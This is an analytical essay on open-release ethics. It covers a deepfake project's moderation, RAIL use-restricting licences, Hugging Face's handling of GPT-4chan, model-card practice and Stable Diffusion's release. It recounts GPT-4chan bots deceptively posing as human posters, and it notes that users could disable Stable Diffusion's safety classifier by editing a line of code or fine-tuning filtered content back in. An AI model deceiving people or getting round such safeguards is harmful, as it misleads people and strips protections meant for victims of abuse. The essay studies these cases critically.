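One leader thought a filter would do harm by driving users to a fork, a separately developed copy of the program, with no moderators or ethical rules. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that moderation was reaching the people who wanted to make abusive videos. According to the leaders, a rival project already linked to a pornography site whose forums offered technical help, so those people could get help elsewhere. The project was more likely to lose ordinary users who disliked the filter. Nobody had tested either prediction, and Widder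 and colleagues recommended that researchers do so.

### Inevitability and neutral tools

One member said of deepfakes, "This genie's out of the bottle." A leader thought that someone had probably used the program to try to influence an election, but said that person would otherwise have used another app. Some members dismissed deepfake laws for the same reason.

This is an argument about marginal risk, and it was sound for the program as it stood, because the original algorithm had spread widely and deleting the project would not have taken it away from anyone. But the volunteers were still making deepfakes more realistic and easier to produce. On the podcast, Widder pointed out that open-source projects are usually short of labour, so progress may slow when a volunteer leaves. Several interviewees conceded that stopping would cause a delay but thought it would achieve nothing in the end.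 A year's delay still matters to the people who would have been victims during that year.

The interviewees' own remarks also count against the idea that all the tools were interchangeable. One professional thought one rival was better than any other open-source program, and that even the big visual-effects companies might have nothing better. If that was right, the volunteers who built it had made a difference.

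Other members said the program was just a tool, like Photoshop or paint, and that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture. That is a reasonable argument about who is most to blame for a particular video, but it is less convincing as evidence that design has no effect on use. On the podcast, Widder illustrated the effect of design by saying that you can throw a gun like a frisbee, but it makes a bad frisbee. Some interviewees also believed that design matters. One thought the program's laborious set-up put off people who only wanted pornography. A minor contributor guessed that the leaders kept it difficult on purpose, but one leader said he wanted to make machine learning as accessible as possible.

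The paint comparison also works better for products that people seldom use to cause harm. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 96% of the deepfakes found online were non-consensual pornography. The survey counted published videos from all sources, so it does not measure what share of this program's users made such pornography, but it does show that the misuse was foreseeable.

A few members thought more deepfakes would help, because people who saw many of them would stop trusting video. That might reduce the damage from fake news, but it does little for a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video, which can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

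### What the project did instead

In a statement on the project's GitHub page, the leaders welcomed artistic, educational and political uses and refused to support unethical ones. They banned people from their chat server without further warning for even discussing sexual content. They applied this rule to all pornography because they could not check whether the people shown had consented. The leaders often discussed a case in private before banning someone.

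Refusing help was the one sanction that nobody in the project saw as a conflict with free software, since users have a right to the code but not to volunteers' help. The program took some skill to use well, so help was useful. But one leader acknowledged that people could ask for it without revealing what they were making. Another leader sometimes noticed pornographic uses in users' crash reports. He tried not to look, because the reports helped him fix the program.

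The leaders had their own ethical objections to abusive deepfakes, but they also acted under pressure. After media coverage linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub put it behind a login page, and Discord banned some of its members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. He also deleted pornographic images from old discussion threads and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page.

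Companies that host or list a project can change what its volunteers do, even if the licence gives nobody control over users. They can more easily influence a project if its leaders care about its reputation. In this case they applied pressure unevenly. The rival that linked to a pornography site had apparently faced no such restrictions, which the project's leaders found unfair.

### Harm from faults and harm from use

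Widder and colleagues place harms on a scale from those that come from how developers build a system to those that come from how people use it. Open code helps with the first kind. If an algorithm that predicts reoffending is biased because of an error in its code, outsiders can find the error, see who introduced it and propose a correction. One interviewee described a closed face-swapping app whose maker had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it that ran on users' computers. The miner would have been much harder to hide in public code.

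People can make abusive deepfakes with face-swapping software that works correctly, by using faces its developers never intended. Improving the code only makes the result more convincing. Releasing the code lets the public inspect it, but does not let anyone see what users do with it. A company that runs face-swapping on its own servers can at least screen the pictures that people upload.

The distinction is a matter of degree, because how a program works affects what people do with it. It also applies only partly to AI models. Outsiders can test published weights but cannot read them line by line as they would code, so openness does less to expose a model's faults.

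### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer who rejects Freedom 0 can choose a use-restricting licence, which lets people use a model except for certain harmful purposes. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licences to make responsible use legally enforceable. They give developers an option between releasing a model without conditions and not releasing it.

The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. According to the RAIL initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a licence belongs to the family if it restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on the work or a derivative to impose at least the same restrictions. Letters in the name show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. "Open" means the work is free of charge and people may license derivatives as they like, provided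 they keep the restrictions. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an OpenRAIL-M model can therefore sell the result without publishing any code, but must hold buyers to the same restrictions.

Developers can also assemble their own licence. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, studied a website that builds a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. People created just over 300 licences there in 14 months. They often chose clauses against disinformation and rarely chose those about warfare, injury or death.

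The Open Source Initiative does not accept any of these as open-source licences, because its definition forbids discrimination against people, groups or "fields of endeavor". It reasons that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." At a webinar it hosted, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, some argued for a separate term such as "responsible source", so that "open source" would keep its meaning. That seems sensible, since people expect to be able to use open-source software without checking whether their purpose is allowed.

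In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAIL licences unethical as well as non-free, as Slashdot reported in *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. Its objection that they don't require developers to publish training data or source code also applies to the popular MIT and Apache licences. Its other objection, that a ban can also keep people from using a program for the common good, applies specifically to use restrictions.

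### How many developers use them

In September 2022, 0.54% of the model repositories on Hugging Face had an OpenRAIL licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million repositories in 2025 and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had a RAIL-type licence and 61.5% had an open-source one.

McDuff and colleagues describe this as growing adoption, and the number of such models has grown. But they also report that an earlier study, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), found a share of over 20%. The share may have fallen, or the two studies may have counted differently. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that machine-learning licences of all kinds made up 19% of the licences they classified.

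These counts don't show how many hobbyists chose a restriction themselves. Someone who fine-tunes a RAIL-licensed model, such as an early version of Stable Diffusion, has to keep the licence's restrictions even if they disagree with them.

Among popular models, use policies are more common but still in the minority. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a use policy for 21.2% and a permissive licence, with no restrictions on use, for 61.4%. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but their model cards and licences contain no reference to it. Longpre and colleagues found that downloads of models whose licences have use policies had been catching up with downloads of those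 whose licences don't.

### Whether the restrictions survive

Most derivative models keep their parent's licence, and those that change it usually move to more permissive terms. Laufer and colleagues found a ranking of the 20 most common licences in which 84% of changes moved down the list. The top five were Google's Gemma licence, two of Meta's Llama licences and two RAIL licences. When derivatives of Gemma-licensed models changed licence, they most often moved to Apache or MIT terms, which contain no use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure to be open influences developers more than fear of legal action.

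The restrictions are kept much less often when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt and colleagues traced popular models into about 136,000 code repositories on GitHub in 2025. Only 0.4% of the applications that used a model with a machine-learning licence had that kind of licence themselves. Their follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), found 4.2% in a different sample. One of the models was StarCoder, which writes code and has a licence that forbids certain uses. Of the 321 applications built on it that declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's terms.

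These figures probably overstate how often people break the rules. Jewitt and colleagues compared licence labels, and an application's label may cover only the programmer's own code. They found the applications by searching code for model names, so many of these applications presumably download the model from Hugging Face rather than distributing the weights. The result also depends heavily on how compatibility is judged. The 2025 audit classed 35.5% of the links between models and applications as violations, but the figure was 3.2% under the European Union's compatibility table.

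Still, someone who installs one of these applications may never learn that some uses of the model inside it are forbidden, and a restriction they don't know about can't dissuade them, whatever its legal force.

### Who could enforce them

A licence gives permission to do something that copyright would otherwise prevent. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, users need no permission, and the licence's conditions lose most of their legal force. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States, because they may be purely functional and copyright does not protect functional things.

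The developer could argue instead that the terms are a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. US courts are also often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Suppose Ana releases a model, Ben fine-tunes it, and Carla uses Ben's version to harass someone. Carla has never dealt with Ana. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports an argument that Ben has no duty to enforce the restrictions against Carla, and that Ana cannot sue her.

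Ana would also have to find out what Carla had done. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for tracking whether users obey these licences are "severely lacking", and that academics and small organisations would struggle most. She would then need money for a lawyer. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator who had gone to court to enforce its use terms. Stable Diffusion was an ideal test case, since its licence forbids using the model to harass people and many had used it to make non-consensual sexual images. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used open models this way, but that was a public case under state law.

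In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell wondered how much the licence was meant to express concern and how much to pursue abusers. Expressing concern can have some effect, as the face-swapping project's statement did on its own community. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leader of a movement for ethical software licences, told Widder that companies and their lawyers care a great deal about what a licence says. A licence that restricts use may therefore deter a company that wants to sell surveillance software, but do very little to stop an anonymous person making deepfakes at home.

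Some developers now ask users to agree to a use policy before downloading a model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of open models from Switzerland with an Apache licence and a gated download that records each user's agreement. This answers the objection that users never saw the terms. But Chae and colleagues argue that the Apache licence grants rights too broad to allow use restrictions, and anyone who gets the files from a friend has not agreed to the policy. The Apertus developers do not claim that their arrangement is legally sufficient.

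A model hub can enforce a licence without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned singing model based on China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a custom licence on one of the components and said people were clearly using the model for political purposes, which the licence prohibited. Because Hugging Face controlled the page, it could remove the model without proving that anyone owned the weights.

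## GPT-4chan and the documentation of models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face had almost no written rules for judging models in June 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained to imitate the users of a hateful forum. Hugging Face's staff first kept the model online, then restricted it and finally blocked it, within about ten days. The YouTuber had accurately described the model's dangers on its model card and released it anyway, so the case is also relevant to whether documentation makes developers more careful.

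### The bots and the upload

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher, makes videos that explain AI papers. He took GPT-J, one of EleutherAI's models, and fine-tuned it on 3.3 million discussion threads from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Many of the board's users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. Other researchers had already published the threads as a dataset. Kilcher said the idea came to him after Elon Musk claimed that Twitter had far more bots than it admitted, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

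Kilcher named the model GPT-4chan and used it to run nine bots that posed as people on /pol/. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) describes a video in which Kilcher said the bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. After a few days, users worked out that they were talking to bots. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) reports that Kilcher then adjusted the bots and returned them to the board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in total.

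He published the video on 3 June and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, where visitors could try the model in their browsers. He released code for running it on a server, but not the code for the bots. On the model card he warned that the model would very probably produce hateful text. He strongly recommended that nobody use it in the real world without understanding its behaviour and setting strict limits.

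Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied to critics on the model's discussion page. He disapproved of the bots, but said that after much internal debate the company had decided to keep the model, because Kilcher had warned people about it and the browser demo was now off. He thought researchers could use it to study the kind of text that larger models also learn from. Users answered that people had already downloaded the model over a thousand times. On 7 June, Delangue announced that his staff had rushed out a first version of gating and applied it to GPT-4chan (Fortune, 2022). Soon afterwards Hugging Face blocked all downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

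Hugging Face's terms of service let it remove anything that concerned it, at its sole discretion. But *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that the company had no content policy that covered GPT-4chan. Its staff had to decide what they objected to while people kept downloading the model.

### Objections to the bots and to the release

Much of the criticism concerned the bots. In *Decision to Post*, the thread where Delangue replied, KCramer wrote that they could understand training a model on 4chan posts but not letting it post 30,000 messages unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, said the project experimented on people, many of them teenagers, without their consent, and that no ethics board would have approved it.

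On 21 June two Stanford professors, Liang and Reich (2022), circulated a statement condemning the deployment. By 5 July 360 people had signed it, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. Liang and Reich objected that Kilcher had deceptively posted hateful comments without disclosing that a bot wrote them. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, and made no separate argument against publishing the weights.

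Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the bots were a prank. He said that nobody on 4chan was hurt, because bots and vile language are normal there. That may be true of most readers, though he had no measurements to support it. His argument doesn't address the complaint about deception, and it doesn't justify releasing the model, since anyone with the weights could run it on a site where such posts are not normal.

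Oakden-Rayner objected to letting anyone download GPT-4chan, though not to building and testing it. She proposed that researchers register, describe their project and sign an agreement to get access, as they do for some medical data. Kilcher responded by asking her for a concrete harm that people could cause with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words.

Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student who also signed the statement, answered Kilcher in The Gradient (2022). He argued that although the base model and the dataset were both public, someone still had to combine them, and Kilcher had done so and published the result with code for running it. Kilcher thought this made little difference because most websites require users to log in, which would stop bots like his, and even 4chan had eventually blocked him. He also found it hard to get the model to produce text about a chosen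 target.

Kilcher was probably right that a skilled programmer didn't need his help. The release mattered more to people who could run a model but not train one, and nobody knows how many of the 1,400 downloads were theirs. Kurenkov wrote that the people downloading it were clearly not all academics, but he had no data on who they were. Cramer tried the demo four times, got offensive replies three times, and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four tries are too few to support that estimate, but they do show that ordinary prompts could produce abuse.

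Kilcher's demand for proof of harm was less reasonable, because he made it within days of the upload and an anonymous post doesn't show which model wrote it. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that people should not have to wait for it to happen before objecting.

Kilcher argued for releasing the weights mainly so that others could reproduce his results. GPT-4chan had scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov pointed out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Suppose guessing scores 25% and a model that has learned popular myths scores 20%. Further training on unrelated text may make the model repeat the myths less often and answer more randomly, which raises its score without making it more truthful. Kilcher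 said the result exposed a weakness in the test. That is a legitimate finding, and other researchers would need the model to check it.

But researchers would not have needed a public download. Kilcher had asked them to contact him if they wanted the logs of the bots' conversations, and he could have shared the weights the same way. This would have kept most of the research benefit and only required him to answer some emails.

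### What Hugging Face requires

Hugging Face wrote most of its rules after this episode. Its August 2022 content policy set guidelines for comments but, for models, only invited public discussion. Since June 2023 a single list of restricted content has covered both comments and models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* notes that staff also consider a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) described consent as a core value and said the company would intervene in disputes between users and authors only when necessary.

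Every uploader must follow Hugging Face's content policy. According to the text in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, the policy forbids, among other things, content that promotes hate speech, sexual content made without consent, any sexual content involving minors, and terrorist content. Staff could cite the hate-speech rule against a model like GPT-4chan, but they would have to decide whether a model that imitates hate speech also promotes it. Hugging Face can disable or remove a model and suspend or close the uploader's account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body.

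Before uploading a model, developers must also take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. eSafety (2025), Australia's online safety regulator, announced this change after raising concerns with Hugging Face, and said it covered all account holders. However, ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which quotes the clause as it stood in August 2026, labels it as a duty of Australian users, so it is unclear whether it applies to users elsewhere. SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government* reports that Hugging Face must enforce the clause when it learns of a breach or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million.

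Hugging Face leaves the use of its other tools mostly to the author. It encourages model cards but will host a model without one, and it lets the author decide whether to gate a model. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, groups of gated models use automatic approval by default, which admits anyone who agrees to share their contact details. The author then learns who wants the models, but can screen people only by switching to manual review and reading the requests.

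Authors can also label a model "not for all audiences". Visitors then see a warning that they can click through, and they can turn such warnings off in their settings. Hugging Face staff sometimes ask for the label, as lunarflu did in *Add "Not for all audiences" (NFAA, similar to NSFW) tag to model*. The label protects people from seeing something unexpectedly, but has no effect on someone who is looking for the model.

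Anyone can report a model, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that doing so opens a public discussion. Authors and other users can see and answer the complaint. A public complaint can also expose the person who makes it to abuse. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising GPT-4chan, and Kilcher condemned those messages.

Hugging Face does not catch everything its policy forbids. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described models that users had re-uploaded after the image-model site Civitai deleted them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models whose file names advertised pornography of female celebrities. In July 2026 the European Commission said it was examining similar allegations from a research report, according to Brandstätter (2026).

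*Moderating Model Marketplaces* offers one explanation for such gaps. Moderators can judge a model by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by what people might do with it. Intended use is the easiest to check, because the title and model card usually reveal it. Evidence of misuse is harder to obtain, and predicting misuse takes expertise and time. But if moderators rely on descriptions, a developer who describes an abusive model frankly is more likely to have it removed than one who gives it a bland name. Transformer found a model for making videos of one celebrity whose file name didn't mention pornography, although it was stored among many models clearly meant for making pornography.

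### What developers write on model cards

Kilcher's model card was more candid than many. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. The interviews lasted 30 to 65 minutes, and nine of the developers also let the researchers analyse their model cards. Fourteen had fine-tuned models, and eight worked at least partly as individuals. All 17 volunteered for a study of documentation, and the researchers sought out the makers of popular models, so the average hobbyist probably documents models less carefully.

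Several of the developers doubted that the norms of responsible AI, such as reporting a model's biases and foreseeable misuses, applied to open projects. They were used to short instructions and informal help. One, who makes models for writing stories, said users skip the documentation and ask him on Discord what the model does. Others had documented such problems and were disappointed by the response. One, whose team had tested its model for offensive output and written up the results, said users approved of the section but didn't find it necessary. Another, an academic, had never received feedback on his section about bias.

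Their impression fits what users discuss in public. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 language models on Hugging Face. Only four were about bias or moderation, while 72 were about documentation and 137 about access and licensing. The study sampled heavily discussed models, many from large companies, and excluded any whose discussions were mainly political or non-technical, so it is weak evidence of how users react to a deliberately offensive model.

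Developers also tended to report what was easy to measure. One tested for gender, race and age bias because a simple standard test existed. He did not test for hallucinations, or invented facts, because he rarely saw companies do so. Another said he would choose whichever property was "the easiest and most quantifiable to document". He considered toxicity too dependent on culture to measure, although researchers have measured it across cultures.

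Some developers had reasons to withhold information about their models. Describing the training data could help a competitor or reveal that the data included copyrighted material. A developer at a startup believed tests for hallucination and bias were available, but his company was promoting its models' efficiency and postponed the tests. Another developer asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses.

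### Who should document the risks

The developers disagreed about who was responsible for reporting a model's problems. One thought he didn't need to report gender bias because his training data and base model were public, and he assumed somebody else was probably checking. This is risky because a base model's card doesn't cover changes that somebody makes later. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their base models to produce toxic text.

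Other developers left further testing to their users. A developer of compressed models told readers to test them again for their own purposes. This is sensible because the same model can work well in one application and badly in another, but it assumes that users will run the tests.

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 programmers who build software with existing models for about an hour each, surveyed 86 and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from a public database of AI failures. The programmers were concerned about data, the model's behaviour, and misuse or exploitation by others. Most were well aware that models can fail, but their precautions were often inadequate at the start of a project, when they were preparing and choosing a model. They lacked concrete guidelines, and many found the documentation poor.

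So the model's maker may leave the testing to the programmer, and the programmer may choose the model before testing it, guided only by a model card with little detail. The two studies are based on interviews with different people, so they can't show how often both happen with the same model. Gao and colleagues also excluded strictly safety-critical software, where the law or industry standards already require more testing.

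Developers who had help documented risks better. In one team, the organisation's ethics staff tested the model and helped write the section on risks, the only part of the card the developers didn't write on their own. The academic developer said that people who build models are not necessarily trained to evaluate harm and don't know where to start. His team could only give a general warning that such models make things up. An individual at home has even less support, and a general warning may be all they can honestly write.

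A good model card may still attract users. Wu and colleagues compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 repositories and found that the popular ones had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and to code on GitHub. Given one model from each group, a program using these and other features could identify the one with more downloads about 86% of the time. This doesn't prove that longer cards cause downloads, since well-funded teams may produce both better models and better documentation. The sample also excluded repositories with fewer than two likes, which made up 93% of those that met the age and size requirements.

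Wu and colleagues measured 31 features, including the model card's length and whether it declared a licence, a dataset or test results. None recorded whether the card described risks. A developer who follows these findings to become popular would add examples and links, and could leave out the limitations. Earlier studies that examined sections on risks and limitations found that developers filled them in very unevenly.

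### Whether documentation changes releases

Kilcher documented his model's dangers but released the model on the same terms as any other. Kurenkov read the project's public text channel on Discord and found long discussions of the technical work but none of harm or ethics, though the members may have discussed these in voice calls. Delangue gave Kilcher's warnings as a reason for Hugging Face to keep the model online.

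Tang and colleagues interviewed only developers who had already uploaded a model, so the interviews can't show whether writing a model card ever stops a release. One storytelling developer was sure that documentation prevents nothing, because the risk depends on a model's users, whom he can't control. He preferred a licence that disclaimed all responsibility. Another developer pasted the same disclaimer into every card so that people would know his team was not liable.

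Other pressures did change what some developers published. One company withdrew a dataset when it realised that others could make money from it. Another required a vice-president's approval before its staff could publish a dataset. The testing behind a model card can also change a model if developers do it early enough to act on the results. But most small developers write the card alone, for a model they have already decided to share, and nobody has to approve it.

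A host could ask for the model card and discuss it with the developer before the model goes online. Hugging Face could have done this with GPT-4chan, because Kilcher contacted the company before uploading it. Gating wasn't ready, and the release went ahead. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face wrote a few days later that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

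## Stable Diffusion and release decisions in startups

On 22 August 2022, two months after GPT-4chan, the London startup Stability AI announced that anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Hugging Face's legal and ethics staff had helped prepare the release, which was much larger than GPT-4chan's. Until then, a few large companies had kept the best models of this kind on their own servers. Stable Diffusion needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on many home computers.

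### Who built it and how they tested it

Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A second model, the text encoder, turns the user's description into numbers that guide each step.

Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of Runway, a startup that makes AI video tools, led the development of Stable Diffusion, which built on their earlier research. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, training took about a month on the company's cluster of 4,000 high-end processors. EleutherAI and LAION also helped. The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web.

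The developers first offered the model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). More than 10,000 beta testers were also making 1.7 million images a day with it. The public release followed about two weeks later.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in stages, but the model hardly changed between the first stage and the public release. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the public weights as the researchers' version with a few extra training steps. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found no report that the beta test had included deliberate attempts to make sexual images of real people. Meanwhile, 4chan users had obtained a leaked copy and made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, according to the AI Incident Database. The database dates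 the incident to 17 August, five days before the public release, so Stability AI still had time to delay it.

### A filter that users could remove

Stability AI described two safeguards: an OpenRAIL-M licence, which made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a safety classifier, which checked each finished picture and blocked sexual ones. The classifier came with the software but was separate from the image model, and Stability AI told users they could readily adjust it. Users could also switch it off by editing a line of code.

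OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which came out in April, had stronger safeguards because it ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI filtered the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked the output and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it to make non-consensual ones at scale.

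The first misuse of Stable Diffusion mostly involved celebrities, whose faces the model could already generate. In September a technique called DreamBooth let users train it to generate a new face from three to five photographs, so anyone with a few pictures online could become a target. Although the developers could not have tested that exact tool in August, they could have tested fine-tuning the model on one person's photographs, which was a foreseeable use of open weights.

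### Mostaque's reasons

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told the columnist Parmy Olson why the company released Stable Diffusion (Taipei Times, 2022). He was more worried about who would have access to AI than about the harm his software could do, and he objected to control by "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". He expected 99% of users to have good intentions. He argued that fake images were coming anyway and that people would learn to distrust pictures. He also said that developers in Russia had already replicated the model, and that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release.

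The 99% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a million people use the model, the other 1% are 10,000 people, and each can make thousands of pictures. The Discord discussion was a real attempt to consult others, but the participants already liked the project, and the people most likely to appear in abusive images had no specific role in it.

Olson agreed that someone else would eventually have released such a model. But Google was withholding its own image model, Imagen, because of the risk of misuse, and OpenAI was not sharing DALL-E 2's weights. The first open model of this quality therefore had a much higher marginal risk than the many that followed, even if it brought the harm forward by only a year or so.

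### What a startup has at stake

Stability AI planned to earn money by charging for special access and selling licences to generate famous characters. It also ran a paid image service, DreamStudio. Giving the weights away advertised these products. Hard Fork's *Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?* (2022) reports that within two months the project had 33,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub, and that by late October the company had raised $101 million from investors. A popular model may bring a hobbyist attention or donations, but seldom on that scale.

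Before the investment, Mostaque had said that only the company's 75 employees had voting rights, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. Outside shareholders would therefore have had no vote on the August decision, though the company would still have had an incentive to impress future shareholders.

Citing press reports, Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, suggested in a letter to two White House officials, archived by Vote Smart, that Stability AI had released an unsafe model to help it raise money. The timing is consistent with that, but equally consistent with a founder who believed in openness and also needed funds. Eshoo asked the officials to consider export controls on such models. People around the world already had the weights, so controls could have affected only later releases. The Foundation for American Innovation,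 a think tank, opposed her proposal in *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022).

A company is much easier to pressure than an anonymous uploader. Eshoo could direct her complaint at a named company and chief executive. A company can also lose a lawsuit, and it has money to pay damages. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in early 2023 for training on their images. Since 2025, the attorney general of Arkansas has been able to sue developers of image generators that people used to make deepfakes, if the developers lacked reasonable safeguards.

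Customers and partners also put pressure on developers, though less openly. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports that where regulation is missing or unsettled, reputational risk is often a key reason developers adopt safety measures. Stability AI now filters requests and images in its hosted services and publishes an annual transparency report. These measures protect its business relationships but don't affect people who run the weights at home.

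### The dispute over version 1.5

In October 2022, Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face before Stability AI did. Stability AI called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take it down. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, julien-c told users that Hugging Face did not know what agreements existed between the two companies. Hugging Face flagged the page and invited both companies to respond publicly.

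Runway's chief executive replied that Esser and Rombach had developed the model and that its licence allowed the release, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI withdrew its request, and Hugging Face closed the complaint.

Users in the thread mostly supported Runway, though a few called its version a pirated copy. One user pointed out that version 1.5 was a continuation of version 1.2, whose licence irrevocably allowed anyone to distribute derivatives. This is a good argument that the licence permitted Runway's release. Runway could still have separately promised Stability AI to wait, but nobody in the thread produced evidence of such a promise.

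Some users thought Stability AI had delayed version 1.5 to make deepfakes harder to produce, and blamed Eshoo's letter. If they were right, this was a two-party case of the unilateralist's curse, since Runway released the model while Stability AI was withholding it. A startup that wants the option of withholding a model needs to secure its partners' agreement before training, while it still has bargaining power.

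The disagreement also made it less clear who was responsible for the first models. Stability AI had announced the August release as its own. In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), its response to a US government agency, the company stated that the Munich research group had released version 1.0 and Runway had released version 1.5. It said it began developing versions exclusively in late 2022, and argued that different actors in an open supply chain may share responsibility for reducing risks. *Stable Safety* claims robust filtering of training data only for versions that Stability AI developed exclusively.

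Several organisations built Stable Diffusion. If each says another is responsible for a deepfake, a startup's legal identity may help the victim less than it first appears.

### Version 2 and its users

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022. According to *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company used LAION's filter to remove adult content from the training images. As with EleutherAI's later Deep Ignorance models, users would have to train the model on what had been filtered out, which is harder than switching off a classifier.

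Mostaque's reason for removing NSFW images from Stable Diffusion v2 was that a model trained on images of both children and pornography can combine them. He argued that an open model should therefore contain only one of the two, and he challenged critics to explain why anyone should publish a model with both, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He also told them they could fine-tune the pornography back in. In saying so, he answered the charge of censorship but also conceded that the safeguard only made misuse harder.

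Many users complained anyway. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Others were angry that the new version of Stable Diffusion no longer imitated particular artists or produced convincing images of celebrities. Mostaque said Stability AI had not removed artists on purpose. It had replaced OpenAI's text encoder with a LAION encoder trained on data with fewer famous names. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid legal action.

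The filter also wrongly discarded so many harmless pictures of people that the model became worse at drawing people. In December the company loosened the filter for version 2.1, though it still excluded adult content, and told users that it had listened to them (Stability AI, *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22*, 2022).

Version 2 also had to compete with version 1, which Stability AI could neither recall nor update. During the dispute over version 1.5, one user predicted that fewer people would upgrade to a restricted model. The later counts from Civitai suggest the user was right.

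### What Mistral published

Later startups did not settle on a common standard for testing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that by July 2025 Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight language models, had published only a framework for moderating users' inputs. The paper found no further testing of what Mistral's models could do. Mistral had reportedly committed to the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which recommends safety measures before release.

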